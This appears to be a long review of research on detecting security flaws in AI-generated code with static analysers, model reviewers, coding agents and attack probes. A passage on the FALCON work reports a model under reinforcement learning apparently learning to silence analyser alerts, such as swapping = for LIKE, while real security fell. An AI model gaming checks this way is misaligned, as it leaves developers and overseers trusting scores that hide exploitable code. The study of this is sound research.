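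A ranking can also be wrong because models differ in the kinds of flaws they produce. Suppose an analyser catches 90% of injection flaws but no missing permission checks. Out of 100 programs, one model writes 30 with an injection flaw and 10 with a missing check, and scores 73%. Another writes 10 with an injection flaw and 40 with a missing check, and scores 91%, although 50 of its programs are insecure, compared with 40 of the first model's. This could easily happen as models improve, since they may learn to avoid textbook injections long before they learn which routes need a permission check.

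Comparisons are least reliable when somebody has tuned a model or method to the analyser that scores it. PromSec stops revising a program once its analyser raises no more alerts, so a high score from that same analyser is almost guaranteed. Sun and colleagues partly guard against this by also using a separate set of CodeQL rules to test for 17 types of weakness not used in the tuning. The improvements did not always carry over to these weaknesses. This test helps show whether a model has learned more than the patterns it was tuned on, but it still relies on CodeQL to identify insecure code.

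A fixed analyser is therefore a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same model on a weakness such as SQL injection, provided that the programs work and nobody trained the model on the analyser's alerts. To compare different models, researchers should label a random sample of each model's programs by hand, including programs without alerts, and check that *R* and *f* are similar across the models. On RiskyPy, this check would have shown that the tools wrongly flagged 86% of DeepSeek's secure programs, compared with about 70% for each of the Qwen models.

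## Is generated code harder to scan than human code?

In three studies from 2022 to 2024, static analysers missed many known vulnerabilities in human code. Developers wrote most of the analysers' rules to catch mistakes that people make. A common explanation for the tools' poor results on generated code is that language models make different mistakes, or write code in forms that the tools handle badly. If so, analysers should miss a smaller share of the flaws in human code than in generated code.

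### What the tools miss in human code

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran six analysers on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. They scored the results in four ways, because an alert can be close to a vulnerability without identifying it. The most lenient score counted any alert in at least one affected function as a detection, and the best tool missed 47% of the vulnerabilities. The strictest required the tool to flag every affected function and name the right class of weakness, and the best tool missed 80%. The best combinations of tools missed 30% and 69% respectively.

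The results for Java were worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven free tools on 165 known vulnerabilities. The best tool found 21 (12.7%), and all seven together found 48, missing 70.9%. The tools missed all 38 of the 165 vulnerabilities that were in jackson-databind, a library that converts data into Java objects. Without those 38, the combined miss rate would be 62%.

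*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) examined 815 code changes that helped introduce vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. The best of five tools raised a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, and 22% got no such warning from any tool. These figures overstate how well the tools detect vulnerabilities, because at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

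Li and colleagues tested CodeQL and Semgrep. Firouzi and Ghafari later compared the same two tools' findings with expert labels on GPT-4o's programs. The table shows both sets of results.

| Code | What counts as finding a flaw | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 vulnerabilities in human Java programs | Any alert in an affected file | 15% | 36% |
| The same 165 vulnerabilities | The right weakness in an affected method | 7% | 5% |
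| About 421 insecure Python programs by GPT-4o | The tool flags the program | 34% | 54% |

The tools' apparent advantage on generated code comes from an unfair comparison. The GPT-4o programs were short answers to tasks that each targeted one well-known weakness, while the Java flaws were in real projects and often spread over several methods. Short test programs are easier to scan, whoever writes them. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial Java examples, Contrast had the best combined score for precision and recall (84%), but it found only one of the 165 real vulnerabilities.

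The human collections also leave out flaws that an analyser caught before release. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one analyser. If the projects' developers fixed what the tools reported, the vulnerabilities that later became public are disproportionately ones the tools can't find.

Newer versions haven't closed the gap. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three releases of CodeQL, three of the analyser Infer and one version of Semgrep on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. They measured how often a vulnerable case had more alerts than a repaired one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%, and the seven set-ups scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. This is a demanding test, because a repair may change only a few lines in a file that has many unrelated alerts. Still, the result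 shows that an alert in the right file is weak evidence that the tool has found the vulnerability.

Human code also changes over time, and the changes affect the tools inconsistently. When Tang and colleagues compared earlier and later code from the same projects, CodeQL's 2024 release did worse on the later code on average, while two of the three Infer releases did better. Language models may have written some of the most recent code, so a purely human baseline is getting harder to find.

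The survey by Hermann and colleagues, which covers papers published up to the end of 2024, helps to explain the misses. On average, the analysers in it detect only 2.75 types of weakness each. The most frequent targets are exposure of sensitive information (52 of the 246 analysers), injection (44) and memory-buffer errors (40), while only 12 target improper access control itself. Insecure design and misconfiguration get little attention. There are 99 analysers for C or C++ but only six for Python, the language of most of the tests on generated code described so far.

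Only 11.8% of the surveyed papers report finding a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. This figure is a poor measure of what the tools can do, because an analyser whose developers never tested exploitability is counted in the other 88.2%. Even so, the narrow choice of targets is enough to explain many misses in code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The same C++ tasks for people and models

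A fairer comparison would use human and generated code written for the same tasks. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) both use Semgrep to compare the types and severity of vulnerabilities in the two kinds of code. But such a comparison is fair only if the analyser has the same recall on both, which is the point in question.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, added checks that don't depend on an analyser's rules. They collected 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote the rest.

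Cppcheck and clang-tidy are static analysers. AddressSanitizer and a sanitiser for undefined behaviour report errors while a program runs on the contest's test inputs. ESBMC is a bounded model checker, which uses a solver to search for any input that causes an error and follows each loop for at most ten iterations.

| Check | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck raised an alert with a CWE number | 38.3% | 45.1% |
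| clang-tidy raised an alert about a likely bug | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Sanitisers reported an error (compiled programs) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC found an error (programs it could decide) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Mahmud and colleagues say in their abstract that generated and human-written programs look equally safe under static analysis. This is roughly true of Cppcheck, but clang-tidy flagged human programs almost twice as often, and they could not explain why. Most of Cppcheck's alerts concerned code quality, such as a value that the program stores and never uses. Longer programs have more of them, and at equal length the generated programs had lower odds of an alert.

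The sanitisers found errors 3.6 times as often in generated programs as in human ones. After adjusting for task and for the share of tests each program passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for generated programs. However, 600 of the 614 generated programs with a sanitiser error also failed at least one functional test. Among programs that passed every test, errors were less common in generated programs (14 of 764, or 1.8%) than in human ones (27 of 748, or 3.6%).

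The comparison also favored the human programs, because contest judges had already accepted them, while the models' programs were first attempts. The runtime gap therefore holds for unfiltered output from these models, but it is a poor guide to code that a developer keeps after testing. Broken programs made the generated code look more dangerous in this comparison, although they can make it look safer in a static score.

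### Why the checks disagree

The sanitisers and ESBMC rank the two groups in opposite order partly because they check different inputs. One of Gemma's programs reads an integer `n` and loops while a counter is below `n - 1`. ESBMC reported an error for n = −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, because subtracting one from it overflows. The contest never supplies such a number, so the sanitisers did not report the error. Overflows account for 1,261 of ESBMC's 2,058 reported errors, and many of them may occur only on inputs that the task rules out.

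In another Gemma program, a counter overflows after more than two billion loop iterations. The sanitisers caught this on three of eight tests, but ESBMC stopped after ten iterations and reported success. At least one of the two methods flagged 1,817 of the tested programs, but both flagged only 120 of those.

ESBMC also reached a verdict on only 39.9% of all programs, and the share differed by author. At first it couldn't read 89.9% of the human programs, compared with 22.7% of Gemma's. The main cause was a single line, with no bearing on security, that contest programmers often use to load the whole C++ standard library at once. It appeared in 84.1% of human programs and in none of Gemma's. After the team replaced that line and made two smaller edits, the unreadable share of human programs fell to 21.5%, slightly below the figure for each model.

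These results don't show whether static analysers miss more in generated code, because Mahmud and colleagues did not match the types of weakness that different tools reported. Their published results for each program could be used to calculate how often Cppcheck flagged human and generated programs with sanitiser errors. The comparison would be imprecise because only 43 human programs had such errors, and even an alert about an unused value would count as a catch.

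### Fragments without their imports

Generated code could be harder to scan when a model returns a fragment instead of a complete program. Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024), in *DeVAIC*, give an example like this one:

```python
def load_yaml(text):
    return yaml.load(text)

print(load_yaml("product: iPhone"))
```

YAML is a text format for data and settings, and `yaml.load` can execute instructions hidden in a malicious file. The code calls `yaml.load` but lacks the line `import yaml`. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, tools such as CodeQL and Bandit report nothing because they can't build a syntax tree without the import. But Python can parse the code without it, and the missing import causes an error only when the program runs. More likely, some rules use the import to identify the library that `yaml` refers to. Adding the line and scanning again would test this.

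The example is also flawed because the prompt asked for data from a web request, but the model hard-coded a string instead, so no attacker can change what the program loads. A taint rule should report nothing here, with or without the import.

DeVAIC searches the text of code with regular expressions and doesn't need the code to be complete. Cotroneo and colleagues report that its accuracy on Python code from four models was 94%, higher than that of CodeQL, Bandit and Semgrep. A tool designed for code fragments can evidently do well on them, at least for familiar patterns. DeVAIC covers 35 types of weakness, but missing rate limits are not among them.

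Human code also often fails to build. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects still compiled. In their own tests, 79% of Semgrep's scans had parsing problems or timeouts, although every run reported success. Li and colleagues started with 680 Java programs and kept only the 165 they could package. Studies of human code thus leave out many programs that the tools would fail to scan, which makes human code look easier to scan than it is.

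The models' C++ programs compiled 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 98% for programs written by people. A coding agent that can run its own work can easily notice and fix a missing import. A function separated from its project remains hard to judge, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The same omission in every file

A model may leave the same check out of every handler, and tools that look for inconsistencies between handlers will then miss the omission. If 20 handlers lack a permission check in the same way, a rule-based analyser may report all 20 with a suitable rule but will report none without one. Such repetition could leave average recall over many projects unchanged while making recall on any one project much less predictable.

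People repeat flaws too, as the 38 missed vulnerabilities in jackson-databind show. There is some evidence that models make mistakes at a consistent rate. Mahmud and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times, and the share of programs with sanitiser errors varied by at most 1.8 percentage points between rounds. But a stable rate doesn't mean that the same mistake recurs, and these programs were separate contest answers, not files in one project. To measure repetition, researchers would have to examine whole applications written by people and by models, and count how often a check is missing from every handler that needs it.

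### Fewer injections, more missing permissions?

Whether generated code is harder to scan may depend more on the kinds of flaws it contains than on its form. Models could have learned to avoid textbook injections while still leaving out permission checks and business rules. The Java results suggest that scanners would then miss a larger share of flaws. Together, the seven tools found 14 of 31 flaws in the class that includes injection, but only 3 of 14 in access control, although every tool had some rules for access control.

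At those rates, the tools would find 40% of the flaws in a collection with 80 injection flaws and 20 access-control flaws. If the proportions were reversed, they would find 26%. The access-control rate comes from only 14 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The evidence that generated code has shifted towards authorisation flaws is weak. The models and people in the C++ study made different mistakes. Heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, were about ten times as common in generated programs, while reads outside an array were more common in human ones. But these were contest programs, which have no users or permissions, so the study can't show whether authorisation flaws have become more common. Khan found such flaws in generated web services but had no human-written ones for comparison.

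Vendors' studies don't settle the question either. In Veracode's results, models usually avoided SQL injection but seldom avoided cross-site scripting, which suggests that injection has declined unevenly at best. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes tests of three groups of apps, built from a detailed specification, from a one-line prompt and by hardening an established codebase. Xint sells the testing platform it used, and says that it proved every finding exploitable. Comparing the groups can show how the way an app is built affects its flaws, but not whether people would have made the same mistakes.

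A direct test would give developers and models the same specifications for web services. Reviewers would label missing and ineffective checks without knowing who wrote each service, and researchers would then compare the analysers' recall on human and generated code for each type of flaw. Li and colleagues tested only human code, Khan tested only generated code, and Mahmud and colleagues matched the tasks but used no web services. These results can't show whether an analyser is more likely to overlook a missing permission check when a model wrote the code.

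## What finds the weaknesses that static analysis misses?

A static analyser overlooks a missing permission check in human-written or machine-generated code because it lacks information, such as the name of the function the company uses to check permissions. The team can add that information in a custom rule. They can also give the code to a language model, which has learned from many other programs and may infer the missing information, or attack the running program and see what happens.

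### A rule for one project

Suppose the online shop checks permissions by calling `require_permission`, and the team decides that every route that changes data must call this function. As a Semgrep rule, the decision looks like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: change-without-permission-check
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This route changes data without calling require_permission.
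    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          @app.$METHOD(...)
          def $HANDLER(...):
              ...
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $METHOD
          regex: ^(post|put|patch|delete)$
      - pattern-not: |
          @app.$METHOD(...)
          def $HANDLER(...):
              ...
              require_permission(...)
              ...
```

The first pattern finds every handler. The regular expression narrows these to the four kinds of request that normally change data, and the last pattern discards handlers that call the function. The shop has these two handlers:

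```python
@app.post("/products/<int:product>/delete")
def delete_product(product):
    require_permission("delete-products")
    remove(product)
    return "Deleted"

@app.post("/products/<int:product>/price")
def change_price(product):
    set_price(product, request.form["price"])
    return "Changed"
```

The rule reports `change_price`, which lets any visitor set any price, and would report it even if every other handler also lacked the call.

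However, the rule accepts a handler that deletes the product before checking the permission, or one that checks for the `"view-products"` permission before deleting something. It also misses GET routes that change data and routes registered in another way, for instance with `@app.route(..., methods=["POST"])`. It raises false alarms on `/login` and `/order`, which have to be open to customers. The team can prevent those by defining an empty function called `allow_everyone`, requiring open routes to call it, and changing the rule to accept that call in place of a permission check.

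Somebody who knows the application has to write all this and keep it current. If the team renames `require_permission`, the rule reports every route, and somebody will fix it the same day. It is much worse when the team starts registering routes in a new way, because the rule stops covering them without any warning. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, point out that each new type of defect needs its own rule. Once written, however, a rule takes almost no resources to run and gives the same answer every time.

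### Models against analysers on planted flaws

A language model doesn't need such a rule. Gnieciak and Szandala compared three models with SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code on ten small C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. The table shows the total findings across all ten projects.

| Reviewer | Findings | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 87% |
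| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 81% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 74% |

The models found more flaws than any of the analysers. The paper also reports higher average precision for the models (72% to 78%) than for the analysers (57% to 69%), but it averages precision across projects and counts a project as zero if the tool found nothing there. With the counts from all projects combined, SonarQube and CodeQL were the most precise, although they found far fewer flaws.

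All three models always named the right file but the wrong position within it. Gnieciak and Szandala attribute this to the way models split text into tokens, and they still accepted the findings. A wrong line number is a nuisance in a project of 5,000 characters, but it could waste a lot of a developer's time in a large application. The models also reported up-to-date libraries as obsolete, probably because those versions came out after the models were trained.

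The comparison favours the models in two ways. Each project fitted into a single prompt, and the prompt listed the kinds of flaw to look for, including those the researchers had planted. The planted flaws were mostly standard targets for analysers, such as SQL injection, hard-coded secrets and weak encryption, so the results provide little evidence about missing permission checks or uneven rate limits.

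### A small trained judge

A model can also learn from examples to recognize unsafe code. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used CyberNative, the collection of model-written programs, to train a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to classify programs as safe or unsafe. On 800 programs from the same collection, half of them unsafe, the trained model was right 95.5% of the time and CodeQL 50.2%.

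Much larger models did poorly without this training. GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the unsafe programs but also flagged 305 of the 400 safe ones, so its precision was only 54%.

A judge trained on one collection of code may learn patterns specific to that collection instead of what makes code unsafe. Xu and colleagues therefore hand-labelled 142 newly generated Python programs, 60 of which were insecure. Their evaluation included ICD, a pattern-based detector from Meta.

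| Reviewer | Insecure programs flagged (of 60) | Secure programs flagged (of 82) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 47 | 10 | 84% |
| ICD | 41 | 37 | 61% |
| CodeQL | 20 | 41 | 43% |

The judge's accuracy fell by almost 12 percentage points but stayed far above the other tools'. CodeQL's accuracy was below the 58% that calling every program secure would achieve. It flagged half of the secure programs, compared with roughly a tenth of the secure ones in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample of GPT-4o programs, so the team may have counted alerts that other researchers would leave out.

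The judge takes little compute to run, but it outputs only whether a program is safe. A developer still has to find out why a program is unsafe, and a coding model gets little information to help it fix the code.

### Coding agents on real applications

In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep ran two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. It asked each agent to look for one kind of vulnerability at a time, and its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, reported 330 vulnerabilities, of which 46 (14%) were real. Codex, using o4-mini, reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real.

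Claude Code did best at finding missing ownership checks, which taint analysis does little to detect. Of its 59 reports of this flaw, the one in MITRE's bulletin board example, 13 (22%) were correct, compared with only 2 of its 38 SQL injection reports. Codex had no correct reports in either category, but 8 of its 17 path traversal reports were correct.

Claude Code's runs cost $114, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability, but checking the findings was the greater burden. If a developer needs 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, all 284 would take 71 hours. The results also varied between identical runs. On one application, three searches for missing ownership checks produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. A flaw that is missing from a later report may therefore still be in the code.

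Semgrep sells a static analyser, so it has an interest in showing that agents alone are not enough. It published its counts by type of flaw, but it didn't run its own analyser on the same applications. Nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the applications contained, so the test can't measure recall.

### The models of 2026

These agents are now well out of date. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tests newer models on finding missing ownership checks in four codebases. Semgrep's researchers had reviewed 275 suspected flaws in those codebases and confirmed 144, which makes it possible to measure recall. The table shows some of the results.

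| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| GLM 5.2 (open) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

The precision looks far better than Claude Code's 22% for the same flaw a year earlier. Some of the improvement is probably real, but 52% of the suspected flaws in this set were genuine, so flagging all of them would have given 52% precision. Recall is still low, and even Claude Opus 5 missed more than 60% of the flaws in a run.

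Mythos, a security-oriented model, did surprisingly badly, but the comparison isn't quite fair. It was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of vulnerability at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match the model's findings to the known flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, collected much more favourable reports from companies. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including Mythos, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found some of the same flaws.

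A model's harness is the software around it that determines which code the model sees and which tools it can use. The harness mattered more than the choice of model. The recall of GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and the best result with a specialised harness was 72.2%. Semgrep sells such a harness and acknowledges its interest. It also has a reason to favour this kind of flaw, which, according to its *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security*, provides "a strong contrast to traditional SAST data flow analysis".

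The scores aren't very stable. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave GLM 5.2 an F1 score of 39% (F1 combines precision and recall). In August, the same model scored 27% on what Semgrep describes as its standard set. Semgrep says the rule for matching findings to known flaws affects the numbers enough to warrant repeating the tests.

Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) looks more closely at the hardest of the four codebases, which has 27 missing ownership checks. Five models scanned it five times each and between them found only eight. Semgrep's own product found two of the other 19. The models' reports were based on the flaws themselves. The reports disappeared when the researchers repaired the flaws, but 78% to 100% remained when they renamed the variables.

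About half of the missed flaws were hard to find because the authorisation logic was spread over several parts of the program, but the rest were simple. The models found the missing check in the handler for downloading files, a textbook example, but overlooked the same omission in the handlers for documents, prompts and tools. A project-specific rule should do well on the simple flaws because it treats a function that fetches a document just like one that fetches a file. A team could use a model's first finding to write the rule, then run it on the rest of the code.

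Newer models have appeared since August, including the two that led Veracode's October test, so the recall figures may already be too low. The evidence so far supports using a model as an additional reviewer and running it more than once, but not treating a review that finds nothing as proof that the checks are there.

A model's starting point also affects which weaknesses it finds. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes agents that investigate each alert from Semgrep and Bandit, although OpenAI had argued against starting its own security agent from a static analysis report. Investigating alerts can remove false alarms, but the agents would have to look beyond the alerts to find a missing security check that neither tool had reported.

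### How SPLASH scores code that isn't there

Asking a model for a list of flaws uses only the text it writes. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) also uses the probabilities the model computes as it writes. It gives a finished program, without its comments, to a second model, the auditor. One prompt asks the auditor to review the program for security "as an attacker would" and output the corrected code. Another asks it to review readability and style.

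The auditor doesn't actually write anything. SPLASH goes through the existing program token by token and calculates how likely the auditor would be to copy each token under each prompt. The difference is the token's audit pressure:

d = ln(probability in the style review) − ln(probability in the security review)

High pressure means a security reviewer would want to change the code at that point but a style reviewer would leave it alone. In one of the paper's examples, a program passes a user's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. The style reviewer gives the program's next token a probability of 51% and the security reviewer gives it less than 1%, so the pressure is at least ln(0.51/0.01), or 3.9.

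A missing check has no token of its own, but it affects the probabilities that reviewers assign to the code that follows. In the shop's order function, the line after `quantity = int(...)` begins with `total`. Suppose the style reviewer would copy `total` with a probability of 80%, but the security reviewer would do so with a probability of only 10%, because it is more likely to insert `if quantity < 1` first. The pressure on `total` is then ln(0.8/0.1), about 2.1, which marks where the check belongs.

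SPLASH adds up the positive values within each statement to get the statement's score, *S*. If the security reviewer's reasons for editing are independent of the style reviewer's, the probability that a security fix would begin at that statement is

1 − e^(−S)

For `total`, this gives 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. SPLASH uses the highest statement score as the score of the whole program, which allows it to compare several programs written for the same task.

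### What SPLASH found

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks with functional and security tests. Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder together reported the right family of weakness in only 15% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. They raised the same kind of alert on 12% of the secure programs.

To compare the methods fairly, Rahman and colleagues set each one to flag 12% of secure programs on a sample of 148 tasks. At that rate, the analysers caught 18% of the insecure programs, GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer caught 21%, and SPLASH caught 32%. SPLASH and the analysers together caught 37%, which is a clear improvement but still misses nearly two-thirds of the insecure programs.

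SPLASH is better at choosing between programs. When a model had produced both secure and insecure working solutions to a task, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice and 56% for the analysers. But the auditor did just as well when the researchers asked it whether each program contained a vulnerability and compared the probabilities of "yes". SPLASH's more elaborate scoring is therefore useful mainly for showing where the flaw is.

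SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs and among the first three in 85%. These figures are weak evidence about missing checks, because the researchers used analysers' alerts to decide which statement was vulnerable and left out programs without such an alert. In a second test, on 808 pairs of insecure and corrected programs, SPLASH identified a changed line in 77% of pairs, compared with 27% for a random guess. But this test counts only lines that the correction replaces or deletes, so it also largely leaves out corrections that just add a missing check. The claim that SPLASH locates missing checks therefore rests more on its design than on these results.

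Choosing the best of several programs also requires at least one good one. In 86% of cases where a working program was insecure, all the other working programs that the same model wrote for that task at the same setting were insecure too. This is some evidence that models repeat an omission instead of making it at random, though a test that enforces an unstated requirement would produce the same result.

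A model can't reliably tell whether a program breaks a rule that nobody has stated, and missing resource limits (CWE-770) are a good example. In 98% of the CWE-770 tasks, the security test checks a limit that isn't in the prompt. When Rahman and colleagues compared programs across these tasks, the auditor's yes-or-no answers mostly rated secure programs as more suspicious than insecure ones.

SPLASH takes 20 to 35 minutes to analyze 1,000 programs on one 24 GB graphics card. Reviewing the same number with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $7.30. On the shared sample, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the vulnerable statement first 70% of the time, compared with 54% for SPLASH.

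### When a rewrite silences the warning

Both the analyser and the model reviewer assess a program by its text, which a coding model can change without changing what an attacker can do. In `find_user`, for example, replacing `=` with `LIKE` stops the Lambda rule's alert but leaves the injection in place. If the alert is the only feedback, this edit scores the same as a parameterised query.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* argues for feedback based on concrete attacks. In its method, FALCON, a language model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the new code with hostile input and record what happens. The model doesn't specify the correct result. A separate verifier checks the record for crashes, then applies 21 fixed detectors, and passes undecided cases to a language model.

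To test `find_user`, a probe might supply `' OR '1'='1` and record the query that reaches the database. One detector checks whether the hostile text appears directly in that query. It flags the query whether the code uses `=` or `LIKE`, but a parameterised query passes.

A probe can also produce false evidence, for example by replacing the function under test or by reading a secret file itself and reporting a leak. FALCON discards such probes and any that never reach the target. On a set of repository tasks, it discarded 11% of 24,515 probes. If a remaining probe exposes a violation, the coding model receives the input, the record and the reason.

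The paper compares four kinds of feedback over five rounds of repair, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the code for 119 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the programs worked and were secure.

| Feedback | Rise in programs that the feedback called secure | Rise in working and secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Model reading the source code | 16.0 points | 0.0 points |
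| Model writing complete tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The model reviewer approved more programs each time without any real gain. With CodeQL's feedback, the real improvement was slightly larger than the apparent one. The argument about silenced warnings may still be right, but this experiment provides no example of it.

The evidence from training is stronger. The researchers trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that earn a higher score. When the score was based partly on static analysis, the smaller model's score kept rising while its results on hidden tests eventually fell. This is consistent with the model learning to avoid alerts, although the paper does not examine individual programs to confirm it. At the end of training, 39% of the smaller model's programs were working and secure, compared with 49% with FALCON and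 57% with both, so the analyser's alerts were useful once the model could no longer succeed just by avoiding them.

### The limits of attacking the program

FALCON's verifier reached the correct verdict about 98% of the time when given the benchmark's own attacks, while CodeQL's accuracy on the code was 57%. Finding the attack is harder. GPT-5.4 exposed a flaw in 20% of tasks with one probe per target and in 40% with 10 to 20 probes, so a program that survives a few probes may still have a flaw that another would expose.

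The gains were also much smaller in real repositories. On 186 Python tasks, the best average result was with GPT-5.4, with the share that met the benchmark's security standard rising from 20% to 25%. Like the exploit agent of Pourleyli and colleagues, FALCON has to run the code, which takes longer than scanning it and isn't always possible.

Someone also has to define the forbidden behaviour for each detector. The authorisation detector checks whether a protected record reaches a user whom the task describes as unauthorised. The CWE-770 detector reports code that exhausts its processor time or memory, so it would miss an attacker guessing codes through the `reset` route, which uses little of either. To check for that weakness, a tester could send 30 wrong codes to the deployed service within a minute and see whether it starts refusing them. This test covers the gateway and all four workers,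 which no scan of the Python file can do.

Similarly, a tester can call the clinic's API over an unencrypted connection and check whether it returns a redirect, or log in as an ordinary customer and try to delete a product. These tests take little effort, but somebody has to know that the clinic wants such calls refused and that customers may not delete products. The table lists the most promising method for each weakness, though only the last row has direct experimental support.

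| Weakness | Method best placed to find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing validation | Written limits for each field, with tests generated from them; a model can suggest the limits | Indirect: Schemathesis generated requests from interface descriptions and produced 161 findings in Khan's services |
| Uneven rate limits | A project rule that every route needs a limit or an exemption, plus a burst of requests to the deployed service | GitHub's JavaScript query shows that such a rule is feasible; Rahman and colleagues show how poorly a model judges unstated limits |
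| Misused attributes | A project rule for the required attribute, its settings and its position, plus requests that the service should refuse | Qt's rules already check the order of authorisation steps, but no recall figure is available |
| Weak sanitisers | Concrete hostile inputs that run against the code | One crafted address exposed the flaw in Express; FALCON's probes raised the share of working and secure programs by 25 points |
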